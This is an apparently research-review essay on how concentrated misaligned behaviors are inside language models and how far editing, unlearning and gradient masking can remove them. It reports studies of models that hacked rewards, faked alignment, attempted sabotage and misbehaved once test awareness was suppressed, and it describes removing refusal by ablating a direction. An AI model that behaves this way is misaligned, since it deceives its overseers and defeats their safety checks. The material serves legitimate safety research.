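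Part of the misaligned behavior nevertheless acted through one direction. When the researchers removed the model's own misalignment direction from a few layers, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions left it near 22%. This is consistent with the hypothesis that many weights act through a narrow stage, but only for about half of the misaligned answers. The true share could be higher, because removing an imperfectly estimated direction leaves some of the signal in place. Removing the direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3% but also made the answers less coherent.

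### Concentrated by construction

A low-rank adapter trained briefly on one kind of data may make almost any behavior look concentrated. This is inevitable with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix. Rank limited the adapters in the five-head study much less, since they could add 32 directions to each of seven matrices in all 36 layers, or 8,064 in total. The uniformity of the data may matter more than rank. If every example contains bad advice, every training step pushes the weights in similar ways, and a constant shift in the activations helps fit all the examples at once.

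Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such shifts in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned. They compared each model's activations with the original's on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated prompts. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but lacked the information.

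Ordinary chat training uses much more varied data and left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues also mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data of models that they were teaching false facts. One part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. However, the models often learned the false facts less well too. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow training leaves artificially strong traces compared with realistic training.

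A behavior implanted in this way resembles a single-gene disorder. One mutation can severely stunt a person's growth, and researchers can find it by comparing people with and without the disorder, but ordinary differences in height come from thousands of variants. Finding that five attention heads account for most of an implanted behavior is therefore weak evidence that a behavior acquired over months of varied training depends on equally few.

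Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original also leaves out whatever the two have in common. Drake and Eberstadt detected the misalignment direction in the activations of a Qwen model before chat training. Fine-tuning may mostly have strengthened something that pretraining had already built, perhaps from a great many components, and the comparison would not reveal them all.

The same reservation applies to backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Haseeb and Tahir mention that Yu and colleagues, whose search found small sets of heads and neurons behind refusal, also used that search to find components responsible for backdoors. A researcher who implants a backdoor usually trains the model to link one trigger to one response, which is about as narrow as fine-tuning can be.

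A more realistic test would scatter bad examples through a large, varied training set and then repeat the search for heads, but the behavior may become too rare to measure. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, clear misalignment required about 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad answers, when the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

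## Behavior that arises in ordinary training

Developers don't normally fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of bad advice. If a model on the market deceives its users, tries to please whoever grades it, or behaves better when it seems to be under test, that behavior is more likely a side effect of long and varied training. Most of that training is pretraining on text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

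No published study appears to have measured how many components a dangerous behavior depends on when it arises unplanned in ordinary training. There are arguments for expecting such behavior to be localized and for expecting it to be spread across many components, and there is some indirect evidence.

### What would spread a behavior

Each training step changes nearly every weight. If a behavior grows at rate gᵢ as weight i increases, a plain gradient step that strengthens the behavior, with learning rate η, changes weight i by ηgᵢ. That change adds ηgᵢ² to the behavior. If one weight has a g of 100 and 10,000 others each have a g of 1, the first weight adds 10,000η and the others together add the same amount.

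Developers mostly use Adam or related methods, which divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Every weight therefore moves by roughly η. The strong weight then adds 100η and the others still add 10,000η in total, so the strong weight's share falls from half to about 1%. The real difference is probably smaller, because different examples often push the same weight in opposite directions and many of the weak contributions cancel.

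Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also favors many small weights, because it acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. 100 weights of 0.01 applied to equally strong inputs can produce the same effect as one weight of 1, but they reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.01 (100 × 0.01²).

However, weight decay can also concentrate a behavior in fewer directions. An attention head multiplies a matrix that reads information by one that writes it, with no nonlinear step between them. The smallest possible penalty for a given product is proportional to the sum of the strengths of its separate directions. That sum is 1 for a product with one direction of strength 1, and 10 for a product of the same overall size with 100 directions of strength 0.1. Weight decay could therefore favor behaviors that involve many weights but few directions.

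Weight decay matters mainly in pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, and a typical decay setting of 0.1, it shrinks a weight by only 0.01% over a thousand steps.

In superposition, each concept draws on several neurons, which spreads a behavior across them, but researchers disagree about how common this is. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that networks mostly don't use superposition. When Cammarata examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, roughly nine in ten appeared to serve a single purpose, while 2 to 4% seemed to combine unrelated ones. Africa describes this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, deception could still involve thousands of single-purpose neurons, though disabling them would damage other abilities less than disabling neurons that serve several purposes.

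Safety training might remove the large causes of misbehavior and leave many small ones, much as natural selection keeps genetic variants with large harmful effects rare. Developers train away the misbehavior they find until their tests no longer detect it. This process would strongly correct a component that causes misbehavior on one prompt in ten, but it could easily miss a thousand components that each cause it on one prompt in a million.

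This conjecture comes from genetics, and no experiment appears to have tested it. It may be wrong because a training step changes all the weights together, so it would weaken many small causes at once if their combined effect showed up in the tests. Safety training might also leave the causes in place and add something that overrides them. An engineer could test the conjecture by calculating the effective number of components behind the same behavior before and after safety training, which should rise if the conjecture is right.

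### What would gather it

A model trained on a thousand tasks could learn a separate trick for each, or one strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests two reasons why training might favor the single strategy. One goal for every context is simple, and training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances. By the same logic, a model that seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning, which might weaken if training never uses it.

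*Physics of RL*, a forum post, turns the argument about varied training into a toy model. On each attempt, the AI either reasons about reward or solves the task directly. The equations resemble those that biologists use for competing types in a population. In the simplest version, the probability p of reasoning about reward changes at the rate

p(1 − p)d,

where d is the extra reward that such reasoning brings. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rises at the steady rate d.

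If p starts at one in a million, the log-odds have to rise by 13.8 before reasoning about reward is as common as solving the task directly. If d is 0.1 and the direct approach catches up after 20 units of training time, the log-odds rise by only 2, and reasoning about reward stays very rare. Now suppose the model trains on 100 such tasks at once, and a tenth of each task's effect on the log-odds carries over to every other task. The rate becomes 0.1 × (1 + 99 × 0.1), or 1.09. Over the same 20 units the log-odds rise by 21.8, and reasoning about reward becomes the dominant approach.

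This assumes that direct skills don't also transfer and catch up sooner. In the post's fuller simulations, reward seeking became more likely as the variety of tasks grew, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. It needed more variety when its starting probability was lower. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for the training pressures that make traits more common and verifies it in experiments on several models and reinforcement learning setups.

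Readers of *Physics of RL* raised two objections. First, reasoning about reward takes capacity, and if it helps only a model that already has the skill for each task, improving those skills might be a better use of that capacity. Second, context-specific drives could make good strategies easier to find than a general desire for reward would.

A more basic problem with using the toy model to judge whether reward seeking is localized is that it treats reward seeking as a single quantity, an assumption the post lists as unrealistic. A change that helps on one task can affect another only through weights that both tasks use, but there could be millions of these shared weights, so a strategy that looks simple from the model's behavior may still depend on a great many components.

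### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or closely related methods. These methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

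The researchers then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models performed as well as the fully trained ones or better, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the fully trained models. The weights that were not updated seemed to contribute almost nothing to what the models learned.

The changes were spread throughout the network, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, about 94 billion of them (14%) changed.

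Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000001, the stored value changes only after about 80 steps in the same direction.

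Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so steps too small to change the rounded weights still add up. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step, which is still 7 or 8 million weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) responds to Mukherjee and colleagues, who counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. That threshold can hide real changes in very small weights. Using a test that accounts for rounding, Zhu and colleagues found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes survived rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding that the sparsity mostly disappears when researchers store the weights in 32 bits,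 although the models then perform no better.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change most of the weights, but the smallest changes add little to performance on the trained task. These small changes might matter more for unintended behavior, which none of these comparisons measured.

Zhu and colleagues compared five models that developers had trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. The visible weight changes overlapped more than chance would predict. In one layer, the overlap between two sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated parts of the network in a way that left its answers the same. Which weights change depends partly on the arbitrary coordinates in which the network is written, so a map of changed weights is a poor guide to where a behavior lies.

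Mukherjee and colleagues found that the change to a typical matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it extended along nearly every available direction. But *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rank-1 part of the change, a single direction for each matrix, accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning.

Both can be true because rank counts every direction, however weak. If a change has one direction of strength 1 and 4,000 of strength 0.001, its rank is 4,001, but the first direction accounts for 99.6% of the change's squared size. Improved reasoning seems to fit the hypothesis that many weights act through few directions, although a model has hundreds of matrices and therefore hundreds of such directions. Whether the same holds for deception or reward seeking is unknown.

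### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, even though the data never mention them. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can also pick up violent tendencies this way.

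The effect generally requires that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with a small change δ in its weights. On a given sequence of numbers, its outputs differ from the student's by Jδ, where the matrix J holds the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJδ. The product of this step with δ is proportional to

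δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher in the space of weights, even on data that have nothing to do with cats. The only exception is a δ with no effect at all on the number sequences. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee fails.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It covers teachers whose weights have changed, not those that merely follow a prompt.

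Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on number sequences the teacher generated, is good evidence that traits share components with unrelated behavior. If the weights behind a trait had no influence on the number sequences, the sequences could not pass the trait on. Subliminal learning does not show how many weights are involved, because training on the sequences would move the student toward the teacher whether the trait came from changing ten weights or ten billion.

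Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that most of the effect came from a small set of tokens, at points where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Early layers mattered most, and fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to pass on a trait. The effect looks concentrated when measured in layers, but one layer of the models they used has about 90 to 230 million weights. As with the rank-1 adapters, full training might not rely on a single layer.

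The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adapters (LoRA). Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't easily settle this, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service changes the weights. If adapters are responsible, subliminal learning shows more about restricted fine-tuning than about how traits arise in full training.

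### Reward hacking and reward seeking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, such as 1 for flattery and 0 for none. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

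ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these answers happen to score slightly better, though the grader may reward only accuracy. A training step then makes the flattering answers 5% more probable and the others 1.25% less probable, so the rate of flattery rises to 21%. The increase equals the covariance between flattery and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability, which is 0.20 × 1.05 − 0.20, or 0.01.

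The researchers tested the equation on a small Qwen model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10% to 90% of the time depending on the training run, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. They tracked how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers toward it. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

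The equation applies to any trait of the answers, whether one component or many produce it, so an engineer can use it to find out which tasks strengthen a behavior without learning how concentrated the behavior is. If a trait correlates with reward for a different reason in each task, training could strengthen it through many separate sets of weights.

Anthropic studied a more dangerous side effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as tampering with a program's tests. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage,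 although the training had not rewarded these other behaviors.

This setup is closer to ordinary training than fine-tuning on bad advice is, though the researchers had made the cheats easier to find. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly did not appear. So cheating and the wider misalignment must have at least partly different causes inside the model.

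Safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The remaining misbehavior occurred in situations unlike the safety training, and its causes there could have been strong, so this result doesn't clearly support the conjecture that safety training leaves weak causes behind.

Reward hacking is easy to confuse with reward seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward with no concept of a grader. An engineer who measures only how often a model cheats may therefore combine two mechanisms, and the components she finds could belong to either.

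*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures reward seeking more directly in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two runs differed in many ways, so it is unclear why the results differed.

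### Test awareness and deception

Researchers have done more work on what happens inside a model when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations that seemed to track whether a scenario was artificial. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so the representations affected its behavior and were not just correlated with it.

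Changing a few directions may be enough to alter how strongly a model represents that it is being tested. This does not locate the cause of the misbehavior, because suppressing the representation removed a reason to behave well. The cause was still in the model and could have been concentrated or spread out. The experiment also does not show what share of the model's test awareness depended on the suppressed representations, since others may have remained active.

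The gap is at least as wide for deception. Probes can find directions that distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, but those directions may not cause the deception. Deception also covers several behaviors, such as lying about a fact, hiding a completed action and deliberately doing badly on a test, and these may not share components.

None of these studies measured how many heads, neurons or directions are needed to produce most of an unplanned behavior, whether that is deception, reward seeking, reward hacking that spreads to other misbehavior, or behaving differently when a model detects a test. Reward seeking may be the easiest to study first, because OpenAI has versions of o3 from before and after it increased. Researchers with access could copy the outputs of single heads from the later version into the earlier one, as Haseeb and Tahir did with their misaligned models, and then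 repeat this with larger and larger groups. Outside researchers can run this experiment on Olmo 3, but that model did not become a reward seeker.

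## Editing a behavior out

An engineer who wants to remove a harmful behavior from a trained model can change selected weights, suppress a direction in the activations, or retrain the model. How well these edits work depends partly on how many components produce the behavior, what else those components do, and whether the edit removes the cause or only blocks its effect.

### Three kinds of edit

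The simplest change to the weights is to set some of them to zero, which disables a head or a neuron. Other methods rewrite a single association. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested one called ROME, which could, for example, make a model place the Space Needle in Rome instead of Seattle. A layer's neuron part ends with a matrix W, which turns the neurons' activations k into the vector Wk that the layer adds to the running vector. To make the output v instead when a prompt mentions the Space Needle, ROME replaces W with

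W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a vector with u·k = 1. The output for k is then exactly v. For any other activations x, the output changes by (v − Wk)(u·x), so other facts are safe as long as u·x is close to zero. ROME uses statistics from a large collection of text to choose a suitable u. The edit can alter every number in the matrix, but it changes the output along only one direction.

To suppress a direction d of length 1, the engineer replaces the running vector h with

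h − (d·h)d

at every token. She can make this permanent by removing the same direction from every matrix that writes to the running vector. This is how experimenters disabled refusal in open chat models. It suits behaviors that many components produce through a few directions, because the components' effect along d no longer reaches later layers.

Retraining a model to remove something is usually called unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, divide the methods into three groups. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, often by minimizing

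(loss on text to keep) − λ × (loss on text to forget),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text and λ sets the balance. Preference methods use the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write. Representation methods scramble the model's activations on the unwanted topic. None of these requires the engineer to know where the behavior comes from, because the gradient determines how each weight should change. But she also can't tell from the model's answers whether training erased the knowledge or taught other weights to block it.

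### What a partial edit achieves

Suppose 10,000 components contribute to a behavior, and the effect of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second strongest then has half the effect of the strongest, and the hundredth has a hundredth of it. The effects of the top k add up to about ln k + 0.58, so each tenfold increase in k adds roughly the same amount:

| Components removed | Share of the total effect |
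|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 3,760 | 90% |

Removing ten components is easy, but removing 3,760 would probably damage much else that the model does. No experiment has shown that effects in a real model follow this rule. Under the rule, though, a behavior can have a few conspicuous causes and still come mostly from the many other components.

Removing 30% of the cause can still prevent far more than 30% of the misbehavior. In the threshold model that geneticists use, a person falls ill once their liability to a disease passes a threshold. The same reasoning applies to an AI model if its signal toward misbehavior varies across prompts in a normal distribution. If the model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An edit that lowers the mean by one standard deviation puts the threshold 3.33 standard deviations above it,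 and the rate of misbehavior falls to about 0.04%.

The benefit depends on the starting rate. The same edit would lower a rate of 40% only to about 10%, because many more prompts are well past the limit.

To combine the two calculations, suppose the 10,000 components together raise the mean signal by four standard deviations. Removing the top ten lowers it by 1.2 standard deviations, and the rate of misbehavior falls from 1% to 0.02%. Removing 0.1% of the components therefore prevents 98% of the misbehavior, but 70% of the cause remains in the model. Restoring five heads in Haseeb and Tahir's misaligned models may have worked so well for the same reason.

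At a rate of 0.02%, a model that answers a billion prompts still misbehaves about 200,000 times. People who search for prompts that make the model misbehave will also find the remaining cases much more often than they would by trying prompts at random. The calculation also relies on the thin tail of the normal distribution. If the share of prompts beyond a given point instead fell by a factor of 2.7 with each standard deviation, lowering the mean by one standard deviation would only reduce the rate from 1% to 0.37%.

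### Ten edits to a human genome

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, used the threshold model to estimate what editing human embryos could do to the risk of common diseases. If t is the limit and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, the risk after editing is

1 − Φ(t + 2p₁β₁ + 2p₂β₂ + …).

Here p is the frequency of a variant's harmful version, and β is how much each copy adds to liability, in standard deviations. An average person carries 2p copies and an edited person carries none, so each edit lowers liability by 2pβ. The last column of the table shows the total shift that the risks imply:

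| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Risk after ten edits | Fall in liability, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1–0.2% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% | About 0.9 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |

These are very large effects for traits that thousands of variants influence. For diabetes and heart disease, they come mostly from protective versions that few people have. Suppose 99% of chromosomes carry the harmful version of a variant, and each copy adds 0.3 standard deviations to a person's liability. The variant explains only 0.18% of the differences between people (2p(1−p)β²), because nearly everyone has two harmful copies. But replacing both copies lowers a person's liability by 0.6 standard deviations. So a cause can look negligible in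 an association study and still be an excellent target for intervention, like the enzyme that statins block. Editing would achieve much less for depression because none of its top ten variants are of this kind.

The edits can also differ from natural variants. Visscher and colleagues mention treatments for sickle cell disease that greatly raise fetal hemoglobin by editing the DNA that controls one regulatory gene. The common variant at the same place has a much smaller effect.

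The projections assume that the variants most strongly associated with a disease cause it, though researchers know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. If the top two of the ten variants for heart disease were only markers, the risk would fall by a factor of 9.5 instead of 32. The model also assumes that the variants' effects add up. Most evidence from people and animals supports this, but protective variants that are rare today might interact badly when an embryo has two copies of each. Editing could also accidentally change other parts of the genome or harm other traits. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about thirty years.

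A comment in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), objected that the technology has considerable risks and uncertain benefits. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* pointed out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing.

An edit is easier to test and undo in a model than in an embryo. An engineer can test the edited model on a million prompts the same day and restore the original weights if something goes wrong. Testing an edited embryo would take a lifetime of observation, and its descendants would inherit any mistake.

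### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a behavior is where it has been located. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of patching. This method adds noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model no longer completes the fact correctly, then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to write a false answer into various layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer.

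Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the greatest possible change in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using several editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

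They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. The tracing results may still have been right, since the place where a model stores a fact need not be the best place to change its answer.

Hase and colleagues worked with short factual sentences in a model that is small by current standards, so the result may not apply to behaviors such as deception. They also judged each edit by the answers the model gave immediately afterward. An edit that overrides a fact passes this test even if the original fact is still in the weights.

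### Knowledge that comes back

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They chose facts where knowing one doesn't help you guess another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four of them, and asked it about the fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts in the fifth group, retraining on the other four could not have brought them back.

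The retrained model's accuracy on the fifth group was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. A model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing, so this ratio would be well above zero even if the facts were gone. But accuracy returned close to its original level, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

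In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) found that retraining a model on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. Rephrasing the questions or adding a few worked examples to the prompt could also raise accuracy more than tenfold.

A single block shared by all the facts on a topic would explain these results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the strength of the stored fact, minus a suppression term, exceeds a threshold. Unlearning could raise that term for every fact on the topic without changing the facts themselves. Retraining on some of the facts would lower the term for all of them, so the model could answer questions about the others again. In this account, the facts may be spread over many weights, while the block is narrow and easy to remove.

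Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found more direct evidence of such a block. They identified hundreds of vectors, each representing a concrete concept, in the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

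Deeb and Roger also compared facts from pretraining with invented birthdays they taught the model by fine-tuning. They conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. The same could be true of misaligned behavior, which researchers mostly study after implanting it themselves.

### Whether location matters for lasting removal

If overriding a fact leaves it in place, the fact's location might matter more for removing it permanently than for overriding it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replied to Hase and colleagues with experiments on three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In one task, the experimenters changed which sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Models recall a sport in two stages. First, certain neuron layers add the sport to the representation of the athlete's name. Later components then extract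 it and produce the answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which measure only effects on the final answer, tend to pick components from the later stage. Guo and colleagues instead used probes to find the layers where information about the sport first appears, and edited those.

They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose which components to edit, compared with about 20% when they had edited the early layers. After the edits based on causal tracing, probes could still identify the original sport from early activations almost perfectly. However, the retraining test was informative only on this task. On the others, the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers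 had edited.

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the models stored the facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, chose the location in advance. They further trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and let text about a group change only those weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the details about three of the groups without information about which weights to change.

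Boglioni and colleagues measured precision by estimating the probability that a method would change a random weight from the right set more than a random one outside it. Random changes would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses almost completely. A simple method given access to the right weights scored 0.915.

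The researchers next trained the models on other personal details and counted how many of 100 people's forgotten email addresses came back. The fewest came back after the precise edit, but the best existing method worked equally well for phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

Even the precise edit was large. Three groups occupied 15% of the eligible weights, spread over nearly every layer, so the edit could change many millions of weights. It was precise because it changed the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places, in which case no method could find a set like this.

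A behavior's location may also change while an engineer is editing the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a map of important components made before training, because training alters the model. It reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting some of the components that will matter after training.

### Training for removal

Developers can decide before training where knowledge will go in a network, instead of searching for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that blocks or reweights gradients according to the data, so that chosen texts train only a chosen region of the network. Developers can then delete that region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method still works if developers label only half of the harmful texts. Once a region has begun to specialize in a topic, unlabeled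 texts on that topic mostly train that region too. The main drawback is that blocking gradients also disrupts the training of the rest of the network.

Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles about biology could change only these parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the biology parts off so the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model on the remaining articles as usual. Finally, they set the biology parts to zero.

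Filtering is an alternative to masking that leaves articles out of the training data. A weak filter removed the articles labeled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the model with masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. This is probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which the reserved parts absorbed.

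The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture that included biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Retraining steps until biology returned |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU, which scrambles activations) | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The strictly filtered model had never seen the biology articles and had to learn most of the subject from scratch. The model with masking took just as long to learn it, which suggests that its knowledge of biology was really gone.

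Masking required 5 to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. A little of the targeted knowledge also leaks into the rest of the model. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The rest of the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but nobody knows whether this continues in models thousands of times larger.

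O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. According to Shilov and colleagues, filtered models resist retraining better than models that unlearn dangerous knowledge afterward. The most resistant model in *Deep Ignorance* combined the strong filter with safeguards added after training.

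Filtering also removes useful text. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness. Masking has the advantage of producing two models from a single training run, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

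With these methods, developers can make a body of knowledge much more concentrated than ordinary training would. But they need to recognize at least some of the relevant text in advance, which is easier for biology than for deception. Deception appears in novels, history and reports of court cases, and a model needs to understand it to recognize fraud. Reward seeking may arise in reinforcement learning without any document that teaches it. Developers could perhaps apply masking to attempts in which a monitor caught the model cheating, but Shilov and colleagues tested masking only on a language and a school subject.

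### Side effects

Editing a behavior out of a language model can damage its other abilities. When Yu and colleagues removed refusal from a Llama model, it also became worse at general knowledge. Pleiotropy similarly limits what genome edits can safely do, because a variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another.

Engineers often hope to limit such damage by restricting an edit to the components that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this with three published methods for locating knowledge about fictitious authors. Each method selected 10% of the vectors that neurons write to the running vector, and unlearning could change only those. The score combined forgetting and retention, with 1 as the ideal:

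| Model | Vectors chosen by a locating method | Vectors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491–0.525 | 0.529 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.508–0.542 | 0.582 |

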